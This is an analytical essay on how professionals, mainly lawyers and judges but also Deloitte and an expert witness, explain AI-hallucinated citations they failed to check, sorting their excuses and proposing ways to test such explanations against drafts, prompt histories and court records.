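# How professionals explain AI errors they failed to catch, and what the explanations show about oversight

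## AI errors, human checking and explanations given afterwards

Lawyers, doctors, judges and consultants use AI systems to draft documents that other people rely on. Some of those drafts contain convincing false statements, which the professional is responsible for finding before the document goes out. When the professional misses one and somebody else notices, a court, a client or an employer will usually ask how it happened. Whoever receives the answer has to decide how far to believe it and what it reveals about human oversight, the practice of having a person check AI output before it has any effect. A lawyer who says "I had no time to check" is defending a reputation, and may also be describing a real fault in how the office works.

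Most of the public evidence comes from law, and much of it concerns citations to court cases that do not exist.

### How a language model invents a citation

Plausible but false content produced by an AI system is usually called a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a model learns the statistical distribution of a very large body of text. Models learn regular patterns such as spelling well, but some facts are arbitrary. Nobody can work out a person's birthday from their name, so if the date appeared in the training text only once, or never, the model has nothing to generalise from, even though it has learned how birthdays are written.

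In their formal argument, Kalai and colleagues compare generating valid statements with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above some threshold. They show that the rate at which a model generates errors is at least roughly twice the rate at which it misjudges validity on a test made up of half true statements and half random false ones. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

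The second stage, post-training, should teach the model to admit when it doesn't know something. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" scores zero, so a model tuned to do well on these tests will guess.

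Legal citations seem to be another example of this. They have a rigid form (the parties' names, a volume number, the abbreviated title of a series of law reports, and a page number), but which numbers go with which parties is arbitrary. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at that page of that volume is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* They gave 92 drafting requests to eight successive default versions of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 case citations in the responses. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% with the best GPT-4o version of mid-2024, and 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The study doesn't cover models released in the year since then.

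If errors were independent, a brief with 30 citations would contain at least one false citation about 31% of the time even at the lowest of these rates, 1.23%, and about 87% of the time at 6.57%. These rates cover only cases that do not exist or that have the wrong name. They exclude invented quotations and real cases that do not support the point for which the lawyer cites them. A quick search will expose a case that does not exist, but a checker has to read a real case to find out that it has been misdescribed.

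Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, tested whether models guess when none of the suggested answers is right. Models read passages from US court opinions, each citing a case, and had to pick the cited case's holding, or what the court had decided. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right answer with a wrong one and added the option "none of these". Six generative models still chose a wrong holding between 38% and 86% of the time. They were mostly inexpensive models on low reasoning settings, so the figures don't show how the strongest systems would perform, but many people use inexpensive models.

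The problem extends beyond citations. ChatGPT invented police testimony in a New Mexico murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

### Why a person signs

Long before AI, professions dealt with unreliable drafts by having a named person vouch for the work. In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing, or the party to sign personally if they have no lawyer. Whoever presents the document to the court certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a non-frivolous argument for changing it. A court can punish a breach by imposing sanctions such as a fine or a reprimand. The rule does not distinguish between a draft written by a junior colleague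 and one written by a machine.

This arrangement has practical benefits. A judge with a full docket cannot look up every authority, and the signature allows the court to rely on the brief in the meantime. The signer is also best placed to check the citations, having chosen them or supervised whoever did. Liu and colleagues point out that when filers skip this check, the work passes to opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges. The signature also gives the court someone to question who, unlike a language model, has a licence and money at stake.

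The signer of a court filing must take reasonable care, and a false citation does not by itself settle whether the signer did. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and lecturer in Paris who keeps a public database of court decisions on hallucinated material, lists two cases from January 2026 with different outcomes. In *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security*, a magistrate judge had found that a lawyer broke Rule 11 by failing to verify citations (the court later reversed the sanctions, then reinstated two of them on other grounds). In *Gharavi v. Google*, a declaration cited a Wisconsin case that does not exist. The court accepted that the error was inadvertent and came from relying on Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, and it refused to impose sanctions because the conduct was neither reckless nor in bad faith. The signer's explanation therefore carries legal weight, because whether an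 inquiry was reasonable depends on what the signer did, and often only the signer knows that.

Relying on a signature is a weak point in human checking, because the signature identifies who is responsible for the check but is no evidence that anyone did it, or did it well. People who work with a mostly reliable machine are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept its output without enough independent checking.

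### What the speaker concedes, and what the listener asks

The standard vocabulary for such explanations comes from sociology. Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, studied what people say when someone questions their conduct, and distinguished excuses from justifications. An excuse admits that the act was wrong but denies full responsibility for it. A justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong. In their example, a soldier who has killed offers an excuse if he says that killing is wrong but he was under orders, and a justification if he says that the dead were enemies and deserved it. An apology, in the ordinary sense, admits both that the act was wrong and that the speaker was responsible.

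A lawyer who blames a paralegal for the false cases is making an excuse, while one who argues that the legal proposition was sound anyway and the bad citation harmed no one is offering a justification.

Scott and Lyman list four typical excuses: accident, lack of knowledge or free will, bodily drives, and the fault of somebody else. Listeners accept an accident because accidents are rare for any one person, so the plea loses credibility each time the same person uses it. Acceptance also depends on the setting. Friends may forgive ignorance of a rule, but courts do not because, as Scott and Lyman note, citing the jurist John Selden, everyone would plead it and nobody could refute it. Courts were at first more lenient with lawyers who did not know that a chatbot can invent cases, since this is ignorance of a fact about software rather than of a rule. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become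 Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that by the end of 2025 this plea was losing credibility, and judges had become more willing to impose higher penalties as understanding of AI spread.

In *The Triangle Model of Responsibility* (1994), the psychologist Barry Schlenker and colleagues considered how the listener judges responsibility. Their model links a rule, an event and a person, and people hold the person more responsible when those links are stronger.

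The listener judges the link between rule and event by asking whether the rule was clear about this situation. A consultant whose firm had no policy on AI-drafted footnotes can say that it was not. The link between rule and person depends on whether the rule applied to this individual. A local lawyer who filed a brief written by another firm may say that checking it was the other firm's job. The link between person and event depends on how much control the person had. A lawyer whose assistant ran the finished text through an AI tool after the last read-through can claim to have had little control.

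An excuse works by weakening one of these links. Rule 11 was in effect designed to make two of them hard to weaken, because it states a duty in advance and assigns it to whoever signs. Signers therefore have the most room to argue about control and about how much checking is "reasonable".

Neither scheme establishes whether an explanation is true. In the filings that Liu and colleagues cite, several lawyers blamed a lack of time. When a lawyer says this, it may be the true cause, because the lawyer normally looks up every case but had no time to after a deadline was moved forward by two days. It may also be a sincere rationalisation, a reason the lawyer came up with afterwards and believes, but that did not cause the omission. Perhaps this lawyer never looked up citations in quiet weeks either, and thought of the deadline only when the judge asked. Or it may be a lie, and there was no deadline.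 The explanation is worded the same way in all three cases, but each calls for a very different response. More staff would help in the first case but not in the second, because that lawyer does not check citations even when there is time.

Scott and Lyman noticed that listeners accept some explanations whether or not the speaker believes them. "Family problems" is a reason everybody recognises, so it ends the questioning. The person asking can also supply the reason. In *Cooperative Accounts*, Poulson, Carter and Crowley (2017) describe a game warden who stopped a hunter with an untagged deer and told him that the first thing he had to remember was to tag it. The hunter took up this suggestion and said that the tag had not crossed his mind. A manager who opens with "were you very busy that week?" may well prompt the professional to blame the workload.

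### What court records contain and what they leave out

Professionals in every field explain AI errors, but hospitals and consulting firms mostly keep these explanations in internal files, while courts produce a fuller record. A judge who suspects false citations can issue a show-cause order, which requires the lawyer to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. The lawyer answers in writing, often under oath, and sometimes also in person at a hearing. The judge can compare the answer with the filings and the other side's account, and then publishes a decision with reasons. *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023, was the first high-profile case of this kind. The record is detailed but not neutral, because the lawyers know that a penalty may depend on their explanations.

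Charlotin's database is the main index of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI. According to Demir, it held 2,203 cases on 19 October 2026, including 1,264 from that year. In 933 cases, a party had cited a real authority for something it does not support.

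The growth is steep, though not quite as steep as the running total suggests. Bloomberg Government reported 712 decisions in late December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 matters from the October total leaves 939 from earlier years, so roughly two hundred older decisions came to light only after that report. Greater use of AI, greater suspicion among opponents and more judges willing to write about the problem would all raise the count, and the total doesn't show how much each contributes.

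Few of the database's US entries record a lawyer receiving a professional sanction. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted 1,492 US entries on 12 October, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyer entries carried a professional sanction, and many entries in the database record only a warning. Well under half of the US material is relevant to how professionals explain a failed check.

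The larger difficulty is that the recorded cases are a selected sample. After reading many of them, a law librarian remarked in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught", and then only if the court reported it. An error enters the record only if somebody checks, the check can expose that kind of error, and the judge thinks it worth writing about. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, the court did not determine whether a brief contained hallucinations, but Charlotin ran it through an automated checker he had built and found at least two.

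Successful checks are not recorded either. A lawyer who finds and deletes a false case before filing never receives a show-cause order. Because the record contains failures of human checking but not successes, nobody can use it to calculate how often checking fails. It may also overrepresent crude errors, since a nonexistent case is easier to expose than a subtle misreading of a real one.

These limits also apply to *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (October 2025), the best-known attempt to identify the lawyers involved. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, took the US entries that involved lawyers or paralegals, read the orders and looked up the firms. Removing three entries that did not belong left 114 cases and 129 firms, including two government offices. Solo practices made up 50.4% of the firms, and practices of 2 to 25 lawyers another 39.5%. The plaintiff's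 side was responsible in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. Five lawyers appeared more than once, one of them in four cases within thirty days, which is hard to explain as an accident.

Pfefferkorn describes the US legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would make up much of any list of lawyers' errors even if they checked as carefully as large firms. A fair comparison would require the number of AI-assisted briefs each kind of firm files, which nobody has. Large firms may also catch more errors internally, or their opponents may raise the matter privately. Pfefferkorn acknowledges guessing some of the firm sizes, for instance where a lawyer had no website.

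There is even less evidence about which tools lawyers used. The orders identify the AI product in only 34 of the 114 cases, so readers cannot tell which system produced the error the lawyer was explaining in the other 80. ChatGPT featured in 18 cases, about half of those with a named tool and 16% of the whole sample. Vaquill's later count found a named tool in a smaller proportion of lawyer entries, 117 of 587, and some 30 to 40 of those 117 involved products sold specifically to lawyers.

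## Collecting and sorting the explanations professionals give

Charlotin's database records what a court found and what it did to the lawyer, but seldom how the lawyer explained the error. In 2025, reporters at the technology news site 404 Media collected such explanations for *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*. They started from the database, which then held just over 410 cases, and pulled the court files for dozens of US cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised. They often had to buy the document they wanted, usually the lawyer's response to a show-cause order. They also contacted sanctioned lawyers directly, but very few answered.

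The reporters' collection is good evidence of the range of explanations lawyers give, but it is not a statistical sample and is weak evidence of how common each explanation is. The reporters looked only at cases with a formal explanation, chose which ones to print and lightly edited some of them. They write that lawyers "most often" blame their assistants, but they give no figures.

### Six things a speaker can deny

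Scott and Lyman divide explanations into excuses and justifications, but nearly all the explanations collected here are excuses. These can be sorted further by which conditions for full blame the speaker denies. To be fully to blame, a signer must have used AI, known that it could invent things, written the text, been able to check it, been solely responsible for checking it, and let through an error that mattered.

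**That AI was used.** Above the Law (2026) describes a case in which lawyers blamed a paralegal for the false quotations in their brief. The quotations came from decisions outside the Third Circuit, the regional appeals court whose rulings the brief needed to cite. When told this, the paralegal apparently replaced the citations with Third Circuit ones but didn't change the quotations. The judge saw no need to decide whether AI was involved, because the attorney who files a brief must make sure it is accurate, whoever or whatever made the errors.

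Partial denials of AI use are easy to mistake for complete ones. A Hawaii lawyer told the court that they "did not personally use AI", but they had hired another attorney to draft the brief and weren't sure whether that attorney had used it. Lawyers in Michigan said that they do not rely on AI to write briefs, but that they do use it for research, memoranda, spelling and grammar. Some answers are worse than partial denials. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit (2026) found that a lawyer who had drafted much or all of a brief with AI was not forthcoming when asked about it.

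*When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly said they were "unaware" that AI could fabricate, or had mistaken it for a curated legal database like Westlaw. A California lawyer whom an appeals court fined $10,000 gave this explanation for not checking quotations by hand.

A lawyer in Louisiana gave a stronger version of the same explanation. She said she had verified her citations in Westlaw Precision without understanding that it incorporates AI. The product's name could mislead a reasonable person, and so could some of the advertising in this market. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal research tools, some marketed as free of hallucinations, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. But a lawyer who opened and read each case would have found the errors without knowing anything about the software.

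Some professionals say that another person or a piece of software wrote the false text. A Florida lawyer, handling an appeal for free and inexperienced in appellate law, paid a freelance paralegal to help draft the brief, then read it, finalised it and filed it without looking at the authorities it cited. Other lawyers blame software. One in Washington DC pasted in material from an AI research product, ran the document through the editing programs Grammarly and ProWritingAid, and said he had not known that quotes had been added. In 2026 a lawyer named Little told a federal court in California that his earliest surviving draft contained none of the false authorities. He said the final draft was "markedly different" after he used a tool called OpenCase to refine it (Law360, *Calif. Atty Apologizes, Blames OpenCase For False Citations*). Such an account, if true, explains where the false text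 came from but not why the signer didn't check the final version.

Some professionals say circumstances kept them from checking the AI's output properly. An Indiana lawyer had three days to file and a busy schedule. A New York lawyer had recently lost her husband and could not give her work the usual attention. The Michigan lawyers were assembling some 1,500 pages of exhibits for a midnight deadline when their internet connection failed. These are the most sympathetic explanations in the collection, but some explain more than others. Grief can impair attention for months, while an outage on the last evening explains a missed check only if the lawyers had left the check until then.

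Some professionals suggest that the duty to check was not fully theirs. In Arizona, a judge found that most of the authorities in a brief were fabricated, misleading or unsupported. The attorney replied that the brief's writer was "experienced and credentialed" and that the office had relied on her professionalism. This implies that choosing a competent writer fulfills most of the duty to check.

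Some professionals dispute that the error was serious. In *Flycatcher*, a case discussed in the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, a lawyer protested that "only" 14 of 60 cited cases were hallucinations, which is nearly one in four. A California lawyer in a lawsuit against Apple defended the act itself. ChatGPT had written a petition for the resignation of Apple's chief executive in ten minutes. After minor corrections, the lawyer approved it for distribution as a "legal experiment" that he thought would promote discussion. His defense is a justification in Scott and Lyman's terms, one of very few in the collection.

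An apology does not show which of these labels applies. The bereaved New York lawyer took "full responsibility" for not checking the citations, then in the next sentence gave her husband's death as the main reason.

### Coding a whole response

The labels are easier to apply to a single sentence than to a whole filing. Another New York lawyer's response, which 404 Media quotes from a summary of his filing, is a good test of them.

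He admits to using AI, but only as a "preliminary research aid". He calls the product "Google Co-Pilot", which leaves it unclear which tool he used, since Copilot belongs to Microsoft. He denies knowledge, saying he had "no idea" that such tools could fabricate cases. He apologises for failing to spot the errors, and so concedes that it was his duty to do so. He then denies that he was fully able to check, partly blaming a persistent illness that left him cold, dizzy and subject to bouts of vertigo and confusion. Finally, he denies authorship. He says that after learning of the errors he inspected his office computers and found malware and signs of unauthorised remote access. He also says he compared the document he had prepared on 9 April 2025 with the one he filed on 21 April and "was shocked" to find substantially different cases in it.

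The filing contains three denials, two of which are hard to reconcile. Ignorance of AI makes sense as an excuse if the AI tool supplied the false cases, while malware makes sense if his own draft was sound and an intruder altered it. The two excuses could apply to different citations, but not to the same one. Sorting the response under "illness" or "didn't know" alone would hide this conflict, which is the most informative thing about it.

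Thirteen of the responses in 404 Media's article, coded in the same way, come out like this:

| Response | What the lawyer denied, at least in part |
|---|---|
| California, $10,000 fine | knowledge |
| Indiana, three-day deadline | authorship, ability to check |
| New York, vertigo and malware | knowledge, authorship, ability to check |
| Florida, unpaid appeal | authorship, ability to check |
| South Carolina, haste | knowledge, ability to check |
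| Hawaii, hired attorney | AI use, authorship |
| Arizona, "credentialed" writer | authorship, duty |
| Louisiana, Westlaw Precision | knowledge, authorship |
| New York, bereavement | authorship, ability to check |
| California, "legal experiment" | authorship, seriousness |
| Michigan, internet outage | AI use, ability to check |
| Washington DC, editing software | authorship |
| Texas, absent assistant | AI use, authorship, ability to check |

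Eleven of the thirteen explanations carry more than one label. Ten lawyers deny authorship, and seven of those point to another person, which fits the reporters' impression about assistants. Only one contests the duty, as expected under Rule 11. Another reader would assign some of these labels differently. For instance, the Florida lawyer's inexperience might be read as a reason he was less able to check or as a plea for a lower standard.

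A response that receives several labels isn't necessarily dishonest. A false citation reaches a judge only if a tool invents it, somebody puts it in the brief and the signer misses it, so a complete and truthful account has to cover more than one step. A lawyer who delegated the drafting and then ran out of time will say that someone else wrote the brief and that there was no time to check it, and both may be true. Lawyers' training probably contributes too, because they learn to argue in the alternative, for example that a client wasn't there and that, if he was, he didn't do it. This is legitimate in legal argument, where the court can choose between the alternatives, but it doesn't explain clearly what happened.

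Explanations also depend on the audience. The Hawaii lawyer told the court about a trusted colleague and a failure to ensure that every citation was accurate. The same lawyer told 404 Media by phone that nearly every lawyer uses AI to some degree, that it is a problem only for those who get caught, and that this case, with its $100 sanction, had drawn a news outlet's attention "for some stupid reason".

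### Two federal judges

Judges have their own names on documents that staff draft, and in 2025 two of them had to explain false ones.

On 20 July Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency measure, which according to News From The States paused a state law banning diversity programmes in public schools. The order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not in the case, misquoted the statute and referred to sworn declarations by people who appeared nowhere in the record. After the defendants asked for a correction, Wingate replaced the order and removed the original from public view. Litigants wanted to know how the mistakes had got in. He attributed them to "clerical errors" and declined to say more, as reported in the ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?*

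Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion on 30 June in a securities case against the company CorMedix. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers wrote to point out that the opinion quoted passages the cited decisions did not contain, described motions to dismiss as denied when other courts had granted them, and attributed to the defendants two statements they were not alleged to have made. The next day Neals announced that the opinion had been "entered in error" and had it removed from the docket.

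Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges on 6 October. The eight questions that Grassley (2025) put to Neals are a good model for anyone requesting an explanation. He asked which AI tools and versions anyone had used, and exactly how. He also asked what drafting and review the judge and each group of staff had done. For every misstatement on the defendants' list, he asked what had caused it and what internal review had failed to catch it. He did not suggest a heavy caseload or any other reason that a judge could simply accept.

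The judges answered two weeks later. Neals (2025) called the release of the opinion "human error". A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission or disclosure, against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the docket. He said the root cause was "a lapse in human oversight". Both judges said that an early draft had gone onto the docket before their usual multi-level review, which includes citation checking.

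These accounts are much fuller than the first ones, but they still contain denials. Both judges deny authorship by pointing to a junior staff member. Wingate also defended the word "clerical", writing that he had meant a failure to confirm certain information, as opposed to errors in "core legal reasoning" or in the judgment. That defence plays down the seriousness of an order that relied on declarations nobody had made. Neither judge said whether he had read the draft himself, or how a draft that had skipped every review came to be docketed.

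Grassley had complained that Neals's replacement opinion of 19 August did not mention the withdrawn one. Neals replied by quoting a footnote from the replacement, in which he had acknowledged inadvertently issuing a preliminary draft. He was right that he had disclosed the withdrawal, but the footnote does not mention the errors or the AI.

The remedies don't quite match the explanations. Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, and staff must print all cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft. If somebody posted an unreviewed draft in July, an added review could be skipped in the same way. The printed cases are more promising, because a draft without them is visibly unfinished. Neals replaced his spoken ban on AI in research and drafting with a written one and said he had strengthened the review process, without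 giving details. The intern had already broken the spoken ban and, according to the law school, a strict school policy, so a written ban may not change much unless somebody also checks the work.

Senator Grassley accepted the letters but not the excuse that staff were to blame. In a floor speech published in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, he said this helped explain what happened but "ultimately doesn't matter", because a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. FedScoop's *Use of Perplexity, ChatGPT behind error-ridden orders, federal judges say* reports that a spokesperson for Perplexity, which makes the tool, told reporters it had been 1.84% inaccurate that day and advised all users to check its output.

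### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

The best-documented case outside the courts is Deloitte's review of the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients in Australia. The country's employment department paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 for the review, and Deloitte delivered its final report on 4 July 2025. Readers can follow the firm's explanation from letter to letter in documents since released under freedom-of-information law.

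On 22 August a journalist told the department that the report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that did not exist. It also cited an article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under an invented title. Five days later the journalist asked about a quotation from a judge in *Amato*, a leading case on unlawful welfare debts. According to emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025), the journalist had not found the quoted words in the judge's orders, which did not contain the numbered paragraphs that Deloitte cited. The department's staff had checked the footnotes on 1 July, before publication, and sent Deloitte a list of dead links, stray spaces and missing page numbers. They looked up the sources line by line only afterwards, marking several "Unable to find".

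Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance on 2 September that its team had used generative AI for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of the *Amato* proceedings, and completing and formatting citations from a full list of sources. It said that all team members had received training in the technology's limits, and that they had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

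Completing a citation means supplying missing facts, which a language model may well guess, so the label "publishing related" wrongly makes these tasks sound like typesetting. Deloitte also did not explain how a process that began with a complete source list produced references to two nonexistent books. The statement about training weakens any later claim that the people trained did not know to check AI output against the sources.

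Deloitte added that it had told the employment department about the "nature and cause" of the errors. Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary at the department, disputed this on 8 September. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised at once and described the errors as badly transcribed references, but had "at no point" told the department that AI was the cause. She asked the firm to correct its statement and repay A$97,587.11, the final instalment of its fee. By then, Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

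The corrected report followed on 26 September. In the covering letter, released with Rishniw's correspondence, Deloitte said it had updated the methodology to record the "agreed use" of AI. This referred to a separate tool for analysing computer code, which the department had approved in advance. Deloitte did not mention the citation work in the letter. Deloitte's chief executive did not mention AI when she apologised on 14 October and accepted responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

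According to the September explanation, staff had reviewed the output in line with policy and missed some errors. According to the October explanation, they had not followed the proper review process. The two are compatible if staff did some review but fell short of the firm's standard. However, they imply different ways to prevent a repeat. The procedure needs redesigning if it was inadequate, or enforcing if it was sound but staff ignored it.

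Deloitte never changed its position on how serious the errors were. In its *Statement of Assurance* (2025), the firm wrote that its changes "in no way impact or affect" the findings and recommendations. That may be true, since much of the review concerned computer code, but it is harder to accept for passages that relied on the false sources. The journalist's informant said that Deloitte had used Carney's article to justify a design principle when the real article argued against excessively restrictive welfare conditions. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said the new version contained "a small number of corrections". According to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department then had to replace that version with another corrected one on 3 February 2026.

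### An expert witness and a newspaper

Jeff Hancock, a Stanford communication professor who studies misinformation, could hardly claim not to know that AI makes things up. In 2024, Minnesota's attorney general hired him at $600 an hour for *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to a state law against using AI to mislead voters before an election. The plaintiffs' lawyers noticed errors in his expert declaration, which he made under penalty of perjury. It cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

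The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement* (2024) reports that Hancock admitted using GPT-4o to survey the literature and not checking the citations it generated. He said he had not intended to mislead anyone and regretted "any confusion". In a passage quoted by Tech Edition, he also wrote that he had written and reviewed the substance of the declaration and stood "firmly behind each of the claims made in it". His remaining defence was that the false references did not damage his argument. The attorney general's office said it had not known about the fake citations.

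According to Law360's *Stanford AI Expert Reamed For Erroneous AI-Generated Brief*, the judge excluded Hancock's testimony, would not accept a corrected version, and said she would expect more care with a sworn document than with academic articles. She did not fault him for using AI. His claims may well have been correct, but a court relies on an expert's references partly because it cannot assess the claims itself, so it had reason to treat the false references as serious.

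The *Chicago Sun-Times* and a freelance writer gave different explanations for the same error. In May 2025 the newspaper carried a summer reading list in which ten of the fifteen titles were invented and attributed to real authors. The writer had used AI to compile the list for a supplement that King Features, a syndication company, supplied to newspapers. He publicly took all the blame for not checking it. The newspaper at first said that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. If so, nobody in the newsroom had checked pages that readers would take for the paper's own work.

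### Institutions and individuals

Individuals in these cases tend to attribute an error to their circumstances, such as illness, grief or a deadline, whereas institutions tend to talk about procedures. One law firm, in a response reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), accepted that the duty to verify rests "squarely with the attorney" and then listed corrective measures: a manual review of every citation in its submissions, mandatory checks against official sources with a signed certificate, and staff training.

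The contrast is far from exact. The Texas lawyer in 404 Media's collection, who blamed email trouble, an absent assistant and his own frustration, also banned AI in his office. He now requires staff to give him a printout of every cited case with the relevant passage marked, which is close to what Wingate ordered. The judges' letters each came from one man but read like institutional statements, perhaps because a judge's chambers is a small institution with its own staff and rules.

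An institution, unlike a person working alone, can separate itself from whoever made the mistake. The clerk, the intern and the Deloitte partner all remain unnamed. The partner was leaving the firm by December 2025, according to an Australian Financial Review story reposted as AMediaDragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). Barbara Pocock, a Greens senator, objected that removing "one bad apple" would not change the firm's culture. An explanation that blames a departed employee may be true, but it lets everyone who remains think the procedure was fine.

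The explanation may depend more on what the speaker is trying to protect than on whether the speaker is an institution. Deloitte wanted its recommendations to stand, Hancock his testimony and Wingate his ruling, and all three said that the errors did not affect the substance. Lawyers answering a show-cause order seldom argue this, probably because the judge who will decide the penalty has already treated the errors as serious. This is a conjecture based on a few prominent cases, and a proper study would need to test it.

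### What a reliable count would need

No one appears to have published a systematic count of explanation types in 2025 or 2026. Pfefferkorn's count covers who the lawyers were but not how they explained their errors. The closest is Feldman's *After the Hallucination* (2026), which reviews 100 recent, resolved US cases involving lawyers. But its categories describe how lawyers behaved after the error was discovered, such as prompt admission, delay or shifting blame, and they group together excuses that call for different remedies.

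Outside law, *Would I regret being different?* (2025) reports a count of hypothetical explanations. Respondents described how they would account for a disappointing analysis they had done with AI. They took responsibility in 91 of the coded answers and blamed factors such as poor guidance or a lack of resources in 33. People who face a real penalty may answer differently.

For a reliable count, researchers could first draw cases at random from all the lawyer entries in Charlotin's database for a fixed period. The sample should include cases in which the lawyer offered no explanation, because silence is also a response. Researchers would need to read the lawyer's own filing instead of the judge's paraphrase, and should also record what the judge had asked. In December 2025 a judge in a patent case ordered lawyers to state which AI platform they had used and whether their client knew, according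 to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025). Lawyers answering that order will mention AI and the client whether or not either had much to do with the failed check.

Two people should then code every response independently, giving each as many labels as it needs, and report their agreement for each label separately. The raw percentage of agreement is misleading when a label is rare. Suppose each coder marks 10 of 100 responses "denies seriousness", but only 5 of the responses they mark are the same. They agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither marked, or 90% of the total. But two coders who each marked 10 responses at random would agree on about 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or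 about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. With a kappa that low, the coders would have to sharpen the label's definition and code the responses again before anyone relied on the count.

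## Testing an explanation against the record

Two coders can agree that a lawyer "denies authorship" even if the lawyer wrote every word, so the recipient of an explanation has to check whether it is true by comparing it with drafts, emails, search histories and other people's records, preferably those made before anyone had a reason to defend themselves. Several judges have done this in published decisions, and a managing partner or a hospital department could do much the same.

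### The steps

1. Build a dated timeline. It should cover who drafted, signed and filed the document, who first questioned it, and what the signer had read by each date. Ignorance may be a true excuse in March and a false one in April.
2. Ask for every saved draft and for the complete prompt history, meaning the user's requests to the AI system and its responses, with dates. Screenshots are a poor substitute because the speaker chooses which ones to take.
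3. Look for the false material in the place it supposedly came from. If a lawyer blames a legal database, search that database for the quotation. Asking a chatbot the same question again proves little, because its answers vary and the developer may have changed the model since.
4. Put successive versions of the explanation side by side, and note what the speaker had learned between one version and the next.
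5. Ask what checking the signer did, citation by citation, and ask for proof. The best proof is a verification record, which is evidence made at the time of checking that shows what someone checked, who did it and against what source.

Searching a database and comparing two letters require no cooperation from the speaker, so both are possible even when no prompt history survives.

### Mata v. Avianca

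*Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, the New York case from 2023, is the fullest public example. The trial judge, Castel, set out his findings in numbered paragraphs and tied nearly all of them to a filing or a page of testimony. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not licensed to practise in that federal court. He did the research and writing, and Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, signed and filed the documents.

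| Date in 2023 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 March | LoDuca files Schwartz's written argument, which cites invented cases |
| 15 March | Avianca's lawyers reply that they cannot find most of the cases |
| 11 and 12 April | Castel orders LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions |
| 25 April | LoDuca files eight, six of them invented, and reports that he cannot find the ninth |
| 4 May | Castel orders LoDuca to show cause |
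| 25 May | Schwartz admits using ChatGPT |
| 6 June | Schwartz files a second account, with his prompt history |
| 8 June | Both lawyers testify under oath |

LoDuca swore to the March filing under penalty of perjury without reading any of the cases in it. He testified that he had looked it over for "flow" and large grammatical errors. When Avianca's reply arrived, listing seven decisions that its lawyers could not find, he forwarded it to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz did read it, but neither lawyer withdrew the filing. Schwartz testified that he thought ChatGPT "is finding that case somewhere", and that perhaps the case was unpublished or hard to get.

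When Castel ordered copies of the decisions in April, LoDuca asked for another week, writing that he was "out of the office on vacation". Under questioning in June, he admitted that he had not been away. Schwartz was the one on vacation, and LoDuca had wanted to get him more time. Castel found that the lie hid who had written the filings and how little LoDuca had done to check what he was swearing to. A truthful letter would have prompted the court to ask about Schwartz six weeks earlier.

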